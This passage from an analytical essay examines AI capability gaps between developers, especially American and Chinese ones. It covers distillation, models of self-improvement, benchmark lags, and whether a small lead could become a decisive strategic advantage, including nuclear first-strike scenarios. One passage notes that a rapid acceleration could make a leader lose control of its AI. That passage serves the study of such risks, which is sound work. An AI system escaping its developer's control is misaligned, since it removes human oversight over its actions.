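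Events that month suggest how much followers depend on copying and hardware. Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Moonshot's work. Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) missed its November target for a new model, GLM-5.5, partly for the same reason. The new chip rule could delay both companies further. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) adds that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would advance at half its old pace and fall another six months behind every year.

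These accounts come from anonymous insiders, who may have reasons to blame a delay on outside causes. But if safeguards alone slowed two developers, distillation was probably saving them a lot of time.

Moonshot responded to the safeguards by distilling models from Google and Meta. One leader can't stop distillation by protecting only its own models, because a follower can distil another company's model that is nearly as good. Hardware is harder to replace, though Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that runs on Chinese chips.

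Distillation also works only on models the follower can access. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. If a leader uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, a follower that relies on distillation starts at least six months late. Stealing the weights would avoid this delay.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Would copying keep rivals close if AI made all technology advance much faster? The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many companies and countries sharing the progress. It seemed to follow that nobody would gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive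 strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture but still put the chance that a single project could gain such an advantage at 30 percent or more. His argument has four steps:

1. Several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
2. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.
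3. Leads of that length are common among technology projects.
4. A leader can keep or widen its lead by hoarding its own discoveries while also using everyone else's public ones.

The fourth step is that all projects can use public discoveries, so the one with the most private discoveries is ahead, even if it produces only a small share of all discoveries. This answers the objection that a leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

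Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on people and human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, yet needed four more years to build its own bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. Investors could also fund the leader for years, so it wouldn't have to sell products that rivals could study.

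He imagines a one-year lead that shrinks to six months and is then worth 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. That figure is too high, because at 10 to 100 times that pace, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution for a six-month lead to be worth 30 years.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in the fourth step. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) explains that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of a project's progress comes from public discoveries, the projects are like cars pushed along by a strong wind. The distance between them still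 grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

Suppose two projects each gain 100 ideas a year, and the leader is 300 ideas, or three years, ahead. Suppose also that a decisive lead is 3,000 ideas, or 30 years. If progress becomes ten times faster, 3,000 ideas take only three years, but the leader's 300 ideas now amount to less than four months. The faster pace shortens both the lead it needs and the lead it has, measured in time, by the same factor.

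The leader can still build up its hoard, and will do so sooner at a faster pace. The table shows how long the leader would take to go from 300 hoarded ideas to 3,000 if nothing leaked and the follower hoarded nothing.

| Pace of progress | Leader finds 10% of its new ideas itself | Leader finds 30% itself |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 270 years | 90 years |
| 10 times faster | 27 years | 9 years |
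| 100 times faster | 2.7 years | 11 months |

Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument but still thought a decisive lead was possible. He believed that shorter leads are enough when technology moves faster, and that AI projects could plausibly have leads of the necessary length. He also thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a long enough lead. In this example, such a lead is plausible at 100 times the original pace but not at ten times. After a reader pointed out that leaks might speed up less than technology, Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive lead was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, but he wasn't sure that slow leaks would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads.

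### Does copying speed up too?

Kokotajlo has since made the point about leaks his main reply to Davidson, who sees diffusion as an obstacle to one country outgrowing the world. He argues that diffusion happens at human speed. Engineers who take apart a foreign product need months to learn how to make it, and if the leader is advancing at 100 times the normal pace, the product will be obsolete before they finish. He also expects fewer leaks once AI systems replace the employees who might talk, quit or spy.

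The table applies the copying formula to the earlier example, with research ten times faster, to show how much depends on whether copying speeds up too.

| What speeds up | Leader's own doublings per year | Follower's own doublings per year | Copying rate c | Eventual ratio | Eventual time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 months |
| Research only | 20 | 10 | 1 | about 1,000 | 6 months |
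| Research and copying | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 18 days |

If only research speeds up, the time lag doesn't change, but the leader's advantage becomes very large. The ratio takes about three months to reach 8 and a year to reach 100, so much of the advantage would never arise if the acceleration ended after a few months.

Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as well. A follower that starts with a finished product has more clues than a designer who starts from nothing. Kokotajlo had been thinking of a follower country with only human engineers, while Davidson had been thinking of one with capable AI, either its own or rented from abroad. Kokotajlo agreed that if the follower's AI were as good as the leader's, copying would speed up almost as much as research. But he expects that during a rapid acceleration, AI that is six months behind would be far too weak to keep up.

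Parker Whitfill, who studies the economics of AI, questions whether a follower has to use older AI. Suppose a leader uses its sixth model to build a seventh, and the seventh to build an eighth. A follower that gains access to the eighth could use it to build a ninth without paying to develop the seventh or eighth. Recursive self-improvement would then help whoever can use the latest model, even if someone else built it.

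Some evidence suggests that followers already use a leader's models in their own development work. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments and to advance its research on model design. The US agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its internal software work.

Renting a model provides research help, but it doesn't provide the model's weights, its training data or the computers to train a successor. If a follower's best model is similar to the leader's sixth, the follower may therefore need several steps to build the equivalent of the leader's ninth, even with the eighth as an assistant. The leader can also withhold its best models and limit how much outsiders use the ones it releases. Such a limit could slow a follower considerably, because running thousands of AI researchers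 takes a lot of computing power.

Which argument is stronger depends on whether followers can get access to the best systems. If one developer has a much better model and nobody else can use or steal it, Kokotajlo's argument is stronger, because followers have to copy the leader using human engineers or much weaker AI. If several developers sell models of similar quality, Whitfill's is stronger. Moonshot's switch to other teacher models supports Whitfill's argument with respect to released models. The Mythos models show that a leader can withhold its strongest systems, though it gives up income.

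### Burtsev's model of shared feedback

How much access would be enough to close a gap? Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a way to calculate this. The model starts with a single laboratory and a reproduction number, similar to the number of people that each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ

Suppose a laboratory becomes slightly better at research than it would otherwise have been. The number a is how much this improvement could increase the productivity of its later research. The fraction χ (chi) is how much of that gain survives testing, training and deployment. The number σ (sigma) is how much harder further progress becomes as capability rises. If a is 2, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.8, then R is 1.25.

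The extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between two laboratories' scores corresponds to the ratio of their capabilities. Two separate laboratories with the same constant R therefore diverge when R is above 1, which matches the condition that the elasticity be above 1.

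More staff or computing power speeds up progress but doesn't change R in the basic model. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that a laboratory has crossed the threshold. Even above the threshold, an extra improvement can multiply by at most R in each development cycle, so a laboratory with a slow cycle can't take off quickly.

When laboratories learn from each other, a matrix replaces the single number. Each entry records how strongly one laboratory's improvement feeds into its own research or another's. For two identical laboratories, only two values matter: s for a laboratory's own feedback and t for the transfer from the other. In a simplified version with separate rounds, the matrix works as follows:

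leader's next gain = s × leader's gain + t × follower's gain

follower's next gain = t × leader's gain + s × follower's gain

Adding these equations shows that each round multiplies the total gain by s + t, and subtracting them shows that it multiplies the difference by s − t. The table shows what happens to one extra unit of improvement that only the leader has at first.

| Round | Total gain (s = 0.7, t = 0.4) | Difference | Total gain (s = 1.2, t = 0.1) | Difference |
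|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.09 | 1.69 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.002 | 3.71 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 2.59 | Almost 0 | 13.8 | 2.59 |

If each laboratory's own feedback is 0.7 and the transfer between them is 0.4, neither could sustain amplification alone, but together they can, because 0.7 + 0.4 is 1.1, which is more than 1. As they escalate, they also converge, because the gap between them shrinks to 0.3 (0.7 − 0.4) of its size in each round. A 10 percent lead falls to 3 percent after one round and to less than 1 percent after two.

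If each laboratory's own feedback is 1.2 and the transfer between them is 0.1, shared progress grows by a factor of 1.3 per round and the gap by a factor of 1.1. Both laboratories accelerate, but a 10 percent lead still becomes 28 percent after ten rounds. With the same own feedback, any transfer above 0.2 would shrink the gap.

Distillation that runs only from leader to follower can close a gap without speeding up the whole field. Suppose own feedback is 0.7, and the follower copies the leader but the leader learns nothing in return. Copying still helps the follower catch up, but it no longer amplifies shared progress, because the follower's improvements never reach the leader.

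Burtsev also simulates larger networks. The closed laboratories share little, and the leading one starts with an R of exactly 1. The open laboratories share a lot, but each has an R below 1. The rival blocs put in more effort but share advances slowly and unevenly.

| Network | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years until the first reaches AGI | Further years until the first reaches superintelligence |
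|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open laboratories | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the mechanisms, so the dates are not forecasts. Nobody has yet measured the transfer between real laboratories. But the comparison shows a drawback of secrecy. The closed laboratories gradually diverge, and even their leader reaches both milestones later than the first open laboratory, although the open laboratories put in 20 percent less effort.

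## How large the gaps between AI developers are now

The broadest comparisons between AI developers use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which predicts a model's benchmark score from its capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15. A model at 155 should then score 68 percent, and a model at 160 should score 82 percent. If the difficulty were 120, both models would score above 99 percent, and the same five-point lead would be almost invisible.

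### Lags since 2023

Epoch AI used the index to measure how far China trails the United States. For each day, it calculated how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. This backward-looking lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, and four months at its shortest.

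Open-weight models have been closer to the leading closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026. The 2026 figure uses a generous rule, which counts an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of many repeated estimates, each made from a random sample of the benchmark results. Requiring a higher central score would make the lag six months. The average gap of 8 ECI points also suggests a longer lag, of about seven months, because the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

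The table extends the comparison with China, using Epoch AI's scores up to August 2026. Each model was the best in China when it came out. The longer lag is the time since the release of the last American record-holder that the model had matched, and the shorter lag is the time since the release of the next record-holder, which it had not matched. The last column converts the gap in ECI scores into a ratio of time horizons, meaning the lengths of the tasks the models can complete. On Ho and colleagues' estimates, a lead of about five ECI points doubles a model's time horizon.

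| Chinese model | Release | Points behind the best American model | Lag in months | Time horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1.1–4.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | July 2025 | 2.7 | 3.3–3.8 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 6.7–7.2 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6.9 | 5.7–7.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 8.2 | 5.2–6.0 | 3.1 |
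| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4–5.3 | 2.0 |

The ratio between the rivals doubled from mid-2025 to May 2026, and then Kimi K3 reversed most of the increase. The lag peaked earlier, around the turn of the year. All these figures are rough. Kimi K3's score is 157.3, but Epoch AI's 90 percent range is 154.7 to 159.7, so it could be anywhere from about three to eight months behind.

The forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, appears to be longer. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model has an estimated ECI score of 161. In July, scaling01 extended recent trends to estimate when Chinese models would match it. On those trends, Moonshot would reach that level in late December 2026 and Z.ai about a week later, both nearly nine months after the announcement. The trend for the best Chinese models overall would reach it in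 March 2027, after 11 months.

These forecasts assume Chinese developers keep up their pace. The Business Times has since reported that the new American chip rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which builds on a smaller existing model.

### Why tests of the same model disagree

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it was about eight months behind the leading American models and similar to GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had chosen its nine benchmarks in advance, and two of them used tasks that are not public. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind.

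| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming test) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% |

The mathematics test can't separate the two models because both are close to full marks. The gap between the programming tests is harder to interpret. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public test, or the private test, PortBench, may be harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which has almost the same ECI score as DeepSeek's model, also fell from 73 percent on the public test to 41 percent on PortBench.

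How Kimi K3 compares with its rivals also depends on the tasks tested. scaling01 put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of that index's weight. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of them. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking.

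Hacking is one of Kimi K3's weaker areas, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British government's AI Security Institute and CAISI. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 also failed to run its own code through any of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while the best American models succeeded with about 20. The study was preliminary and used only a few tests.

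Even so, the gap in hacking has narrowed. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model released four months earlier on short tasks, but like one released nearly seven months earlier on long network attacks. An open model may therefore catch up on individual skills before it can combine them in a long task.

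### What a gap of 2.7 percent means

In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the gap looks much smaller, with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. That percentage compares the models' Elo ratings, which are based on people's choices between two models' answers. The ratings are 39 points apart, so they must be around 1,450.

Like ECI scores, Elo ratings have no true zero, so the percentage is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would change no prediction, but the same 39 points would become a gap of about 9 percent. The meaningful result is how often people should prefer the leading model:

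1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

People would choose the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the models were equal. That advantage is small, but it reflects which answers people prefer, and two models of very different ability may both answer an easy question well. CAISI uses a similar scale to rate how well models solve tasks, and GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50 percent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

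### Is the gap closing?

Reports from the second half of 2026 disagree about whether China is closing the gap with the US. In July, Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) described a narrowing gap. In late July, Chris McGuire argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that China was holding steady at around six to eight months behind. The headline of ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) said in September that China was closing the gap. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called the performance of Chinese open-weight models "near-frontier", but attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

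Release dates explain part of the disagreement. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model was 7.1 to 7.9 months behind by the method used in the table above. Kimi K3 came out the next day and cut the lag to between 4.4 and 5.3 months, though the only overnight change was in what the public could test. The gap will therefore seem to close quickly if measured from just before a Chinese release to just after it, and to widen if measured from just after one release to just before the next.

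Unreleased models add to the uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 looked close to the leaders in July partly because American developers were holding back their strongest models. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but if American developers hold theirs back longer, the gap between released models would be smaller than the real one.

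The largest figure from this period is a forecast. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. The Business Times had reported the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot a day earlier, and Ahmed blames the same obstacles, chip controls and safeguards against distillation, so the warning is probably based on those delays. The delays could produce a gap of that size. If Moonshot started five months behind and advanced at half its old pace, it would be nine months behind after eight months. But nobody had measured such a gap in November. The closest measured figure is CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model older than Kimi K3.

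### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the rest

The contest among American developers has been closer. By Epoch AI's current scores, the lead changed hands nine times between March 2023 and August 2026. OpenAI held it for about four-fifths of that period. Google led twice, for 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days in late 2025. Anthropic led twice in 2024 and took the lead again in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5.

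Some of these changes may only reflect measurement error. Claude Fable 5 scored only 0.8 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and each score is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. Still, no developer has kept a large lead over all the others for long.

The next table shows how many ECI points each developer's best released model was behind the leader's.

| Developer | End of July 2024 | End of July 2025 | Mid-August 2026 |
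|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Google | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| xAI | – | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 1.0 | 14.5 | 7.3 |
| Mistral | 2.5 | 12.2 | 20.0 |
| Best Chinese developer | 4.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Google's last figure comes from Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its smaller models. Its newest larger model in the data dates from February 2026, so the company may have been closer to the leader than it appears. Meta was almost level with the leader in 2024, fell far behind with Llama 4 in 2025, and had closed half the gap by August 2026. xAI nearly matched OpenAI in July 2025 and then fell further behind.

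Mistral, a French company, is the clearest case of a developer falling further behind. In July 2024 it was about four months behind the leader. Two years later, its best model was roughly level with OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, a lag of at least 20 months. Over the same period, the leader's time horizon went from about 1.4 times as long as Mistral's to 16 times as long. Mistral's models kept improving, but more slowly than the leader's.

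Comparing countries hides this kind of divergence because a new company can replace one that falls behind. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have each had the best Chinese model at some point since the start of 2025. Baichuan, another Chinese developer, has no scored model after 2023. China as a whole has kept up better than a typical Chinese developer.

### Gaps in computing power and money

The differences in computing power are much larger than the differences in capability. xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking both came out in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 100 times as much computation to train as the Qwen3 model, but Grok 4 scored only 2 points higher. OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computation to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored 4 points lower.

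Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 16-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency would be worth about 18 ECI points. If extra computing power were worth as much, Kimi K2 Thinking should have been much further behind GPT-5. Moonshot must have made up most of the difference in other ways, such as better methods, better data or distillation. American developers also differ in how well they use computing power. GPT-5 scored 3 points more than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the computation.

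These comparisons need some caution. Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the figures count the computation used for training but not for the many experiments that come before it. When a developer distils a rival's model, the figures also leave out the computation that went into that model.

Chinese AI companies earn and invest far less than American ones, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Meta and Google also haven't stayed in front, despite their money.

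scaling01 points out that a country with more computing power can also run more copies of a model, and run them faster. The ECI doesn't measure this advantage. If two countries had equally capable models but one had five times the computing power, that country could run about five times as many copies. American developers could therefore be much further ahead in the total work their AI can do than in the ability of a single model.

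### Early signs of divergence

So far, the leading developers have made their models much more capable, but none has pulled away from the others for long. The best score rose by 36 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, which corresponds to time horizons about 150 times as long. Over the same period, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly overtook one another. The best Chinese models are further behind, but their lag in July 2026 was below its long-run average.

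If progress speeds up, the capability gap between two developers can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. At 14 points a year, a follower five months behind trails by about 6 points, and the leader's time horizon is 2.2 times as long. At twice that pace, the same lag would put the follower about 12 points behind, and the leader's time horizon would be about 5 times as long. Observers should therefore track the pace of progress as well as the lag.

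Each developer's rate of improvement can give an earlier warning of a widening gap than a change in position. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 18 points a year, or 25 if Mythos Preview is counted. Z.ai was gaining 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot 14 each. At those rates, Anthropic's lead over Moonshot would grow by at least 4 points a year. But each estimate is based on only a few models, and part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with OpenAI after falling behind in 2025. The evidence for a widening gap would be stronger if Anthropic kept improving faster than its rivals after taking the lead.

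Private tests would help measure these gaps, because public benchmarks become too easy and developers can train for them. The tests would be especially useful if evaluators chose them in advance and ran the same ones on every new model. It would also help if developers reported when their own staff began using a model. Outsiders could then tell whether a shrinking public gap came from followers catching up or from leaders waiting longer to release. This information would be most valuable if a developer were using its strongest model to speed up its own research, because its lead could then grow for months before any public test showed it.

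It would also help to know why followers keep up. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) asks what the gap would look like if American developers slowed down. The essay separates what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and the use of American models. If the leader slowed down, a follower that depends mostly on the leader would slow down too, while one that depends mostly on its own resources would catch up.

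The safeguards and chip rules of November 2026 are a partial test of how much Chinese developers depend on American technology. If the next models from Moonshot and Z.ai are late and do worse on private benchmarks, that technology was probably a large part of what kept them close. If the models are only slightly late and the lag stays near five months, Chinese developers are less dependent on it than the delays suggest.

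## When a lead becomes decisive and how rivals respond to the prospect

The benefit of a five-month lead depends on how the contest turns capability into results. The same gap in capability may bring a slightly larger share of a market, a near-certain victory or nothing at all.

### From a gap in capability to a gap in outcomes

Economists often describe this step with a contest function, which gives each rival's chance of winning. If the rivals' capabilities are a and b, the most common version is:

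A's chance of winning = a^r / (a^r + b^r)

The number r measures how much capability affects who wins. When r is 0, the rivals have equal chances. When r is 1, each rival's chance of winning is proportional to its capability. A high r describes something like a market in which nearly all customers choose the slightly better product.

| r | Chance of winning with a 10-to-9 edge | With a 2-to-1 edge | Ratio needed for a 95% chance |
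|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 67% | 19 |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 74% | 99.9% | 1.34 |
| 30 | 96% | Almost 100% | 1.10 |

The formula assumes that there is one winner and that only the ratio of the rivals' capabilities matters, so 1,000 against 900 gives the same odds as 10 against 9. The value of r also depends on how we measure capability. If we used the square root of the original measure, r would double. We therefore can't simply apply an r estimated for one measure of AI capability to another.

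Small advantages add up when rivals meet repeatedly. A rival with a 53 percent chance of winning each of 101 independent contests has about a 70 percent chance of winning most of them.

Battles can magnify an advantage in another way. In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester considered two forces that shoot at each other from a distance. If every unit destroys enemies at the same rate k, each side's losses depend on the size of the other side:

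dA/dt = −kB

dB/dt = −kA

A² and B² then both fall at the rate 2kAB, so the difference between them stays constant, which is Lanchester's square law. If 100 units fight 90 equally effective ones to the end, the larger force destroys all 90, loses about 56 and has √(100² − 90²), or about 44, left. To fight to a draw, the smaller force would need units that were 23 percent more effective. If the smaller force let the enemy attack it in two groups of 45, one after the other, the larger force would have about 77 units left.

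The square law assumes that every unit can reach every enemy, that fire shifts at once to the enemies still standing, and that nobody retreats or sends reinforcements. If the units fought one-on-one duels instead, both sides would lose the same number, and only 10 of the larger force's 100 would survive. The square law also leaves out luck, so the smaller force always loses, whereas a contest function with r at 1 gives it a 47 percent chance of winning.

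### From a small lead to world domination

At the far end of the range of outcomes is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that permits complete world domination. The argument that a small lead in AI could grow into one has four premises:

1. AI progress accelerates for long enough to turn a small lead into a large one.
2. The leader's advances spread to followers more slowly than the leader makes new ones.
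3. The leader can convert its capability into power over its rivals.
4. The rivals don't stop it in time.

The evidence on research that speeds up further research, and on copying, does not settle whether the first two premises are true. The premises also affect one another, because faster acceleration gives rivals less time to copy and interfere.

Whether a lead is decisive depends on the size of the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest numbering successive levels of AI capability. AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, likewise thinks the United States would not gain supremacy just by building superintelligence a week before China.

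The argument also assumes that the leader controls its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a very rapid acceleration would enlarge the lead most but would also make it easier to lose control of the AI. If the leader lost control, nobody would hold the advantage.

### Does capability become power?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a few years in superintelligence would be militarily decisive. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks as Iraq but technology that was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would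 give an advantage as large as the coalition's.

However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed this problem with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of nuclear-armed North Korea but can't force it to give up anything it considers vital. Technological superiority doesn't guarantee political control even over opponents without nuclear weapons, since the United States lost to both North Vietnam and the Taliban.

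Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. A leading state could remove this ability by destroying all of its rival's weapons at once, cutting the communications needed to launch them, or shooting down whatever the rival launched.

Destroying an entire nuclear arsenal at once is extremely difficult. Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 warheads, and each outcome is independent. On average, three warheads would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be only 5 percent. To raise that chance to 97 percent, the attacker would need a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each warhead. In practice, the outcomes are not independent. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so overlooking one submarine could be catastrophic for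 the attacker.

AI could help find submarines and mobile launchers by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the other side can respond with simple measures such as decoys, netting over roads and recordings of submarine noise. AI may also help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist of RAND expects AI to act as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective. An attacker that cuts communications may still face retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters that may order a strike if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically.

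An attacker also cannot rehearse its attack, because a realistic test against a rival's submarines or command networks could look like the start of a war. It has to rely on simulations built from incomplete information. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the simulations contained a fatal mistake, the attacker's confidence in success could not exceed 90 percent, however precise its AI's calculations were.

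Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that these obstacles are mostly a matter of cost. If hardware were cheap enough, a leader could track submarines with underwater drones and large constellations of radar and laser satellites. It could also keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, which would only have to stop the missiles that survived the first strike. In the example of 300 warheads, a 90 percent chance of intercepting each survivor would raise the chance that none got through from 5 percent to 74 percent.

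Pimpale expects that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. In his example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, and defence becomes cheaper than attack once the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, before counting the cheap decoys an attacker can add.

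Even a tenfold cost reduction looks difficult. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on producing and delivering what they sell. If AI did all of their research and administration for free, their costs would fall only two- to threefold, so a tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper production and parts. Pimpale expects this to happen, since the price of a satellite part may be mostly engineering and testing. The leader would also need to keep the savings to itself until construction was finished. A follower five months behind in AI would soon have similar savings, unless the gap had widened greatly.

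A leader that could destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons might still make more convincing threats. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage an enemy could do, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic specialists reply that even a few surviving warheads would do unacceptable damage. No formula can settle how much damage a government would accept, so the same capability gap might be decisive for one leader and useless for another.

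### Can rivals stop the leader?

A follower that sees the danger can add missile launchers, steal the leader's models, or sabotage or attack its projects. Theft would be the least violent of these options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop theft by the most capable states. But the follower would still need enough computers to use a stolen model.

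The leader's hardware is also vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A leader can't quickly replace this supply chain, but the United States can also use it to restrict China, so it doesn't generally favour followers.

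Whether rivals act in time depends partly on what they can see. They would notice satellite constellations and missile defences, which take years to build, but they might not notice better analysis of data the leader already collects. Winter-Levy therefore compares the speed at which AI turns into a military advantage with the speed at which threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster than they can adapt, a first strike may seem possible for a period. The leader's own army and government would also take time to test and adopt new technology, which makes such a period less likely but doesn't rule it out.

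A small lead in AI seems unlikely to become decisive against nuclear powers while both conversion and interference remain this difficult. A very large lead might overcome the technical obstacles, but rivals who expect such a lead may act before it emerges.

### Why an expected gap can cause a war

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so two states should normally be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a settlement may be better for both sides, but one of them will later be strong enough to break it.

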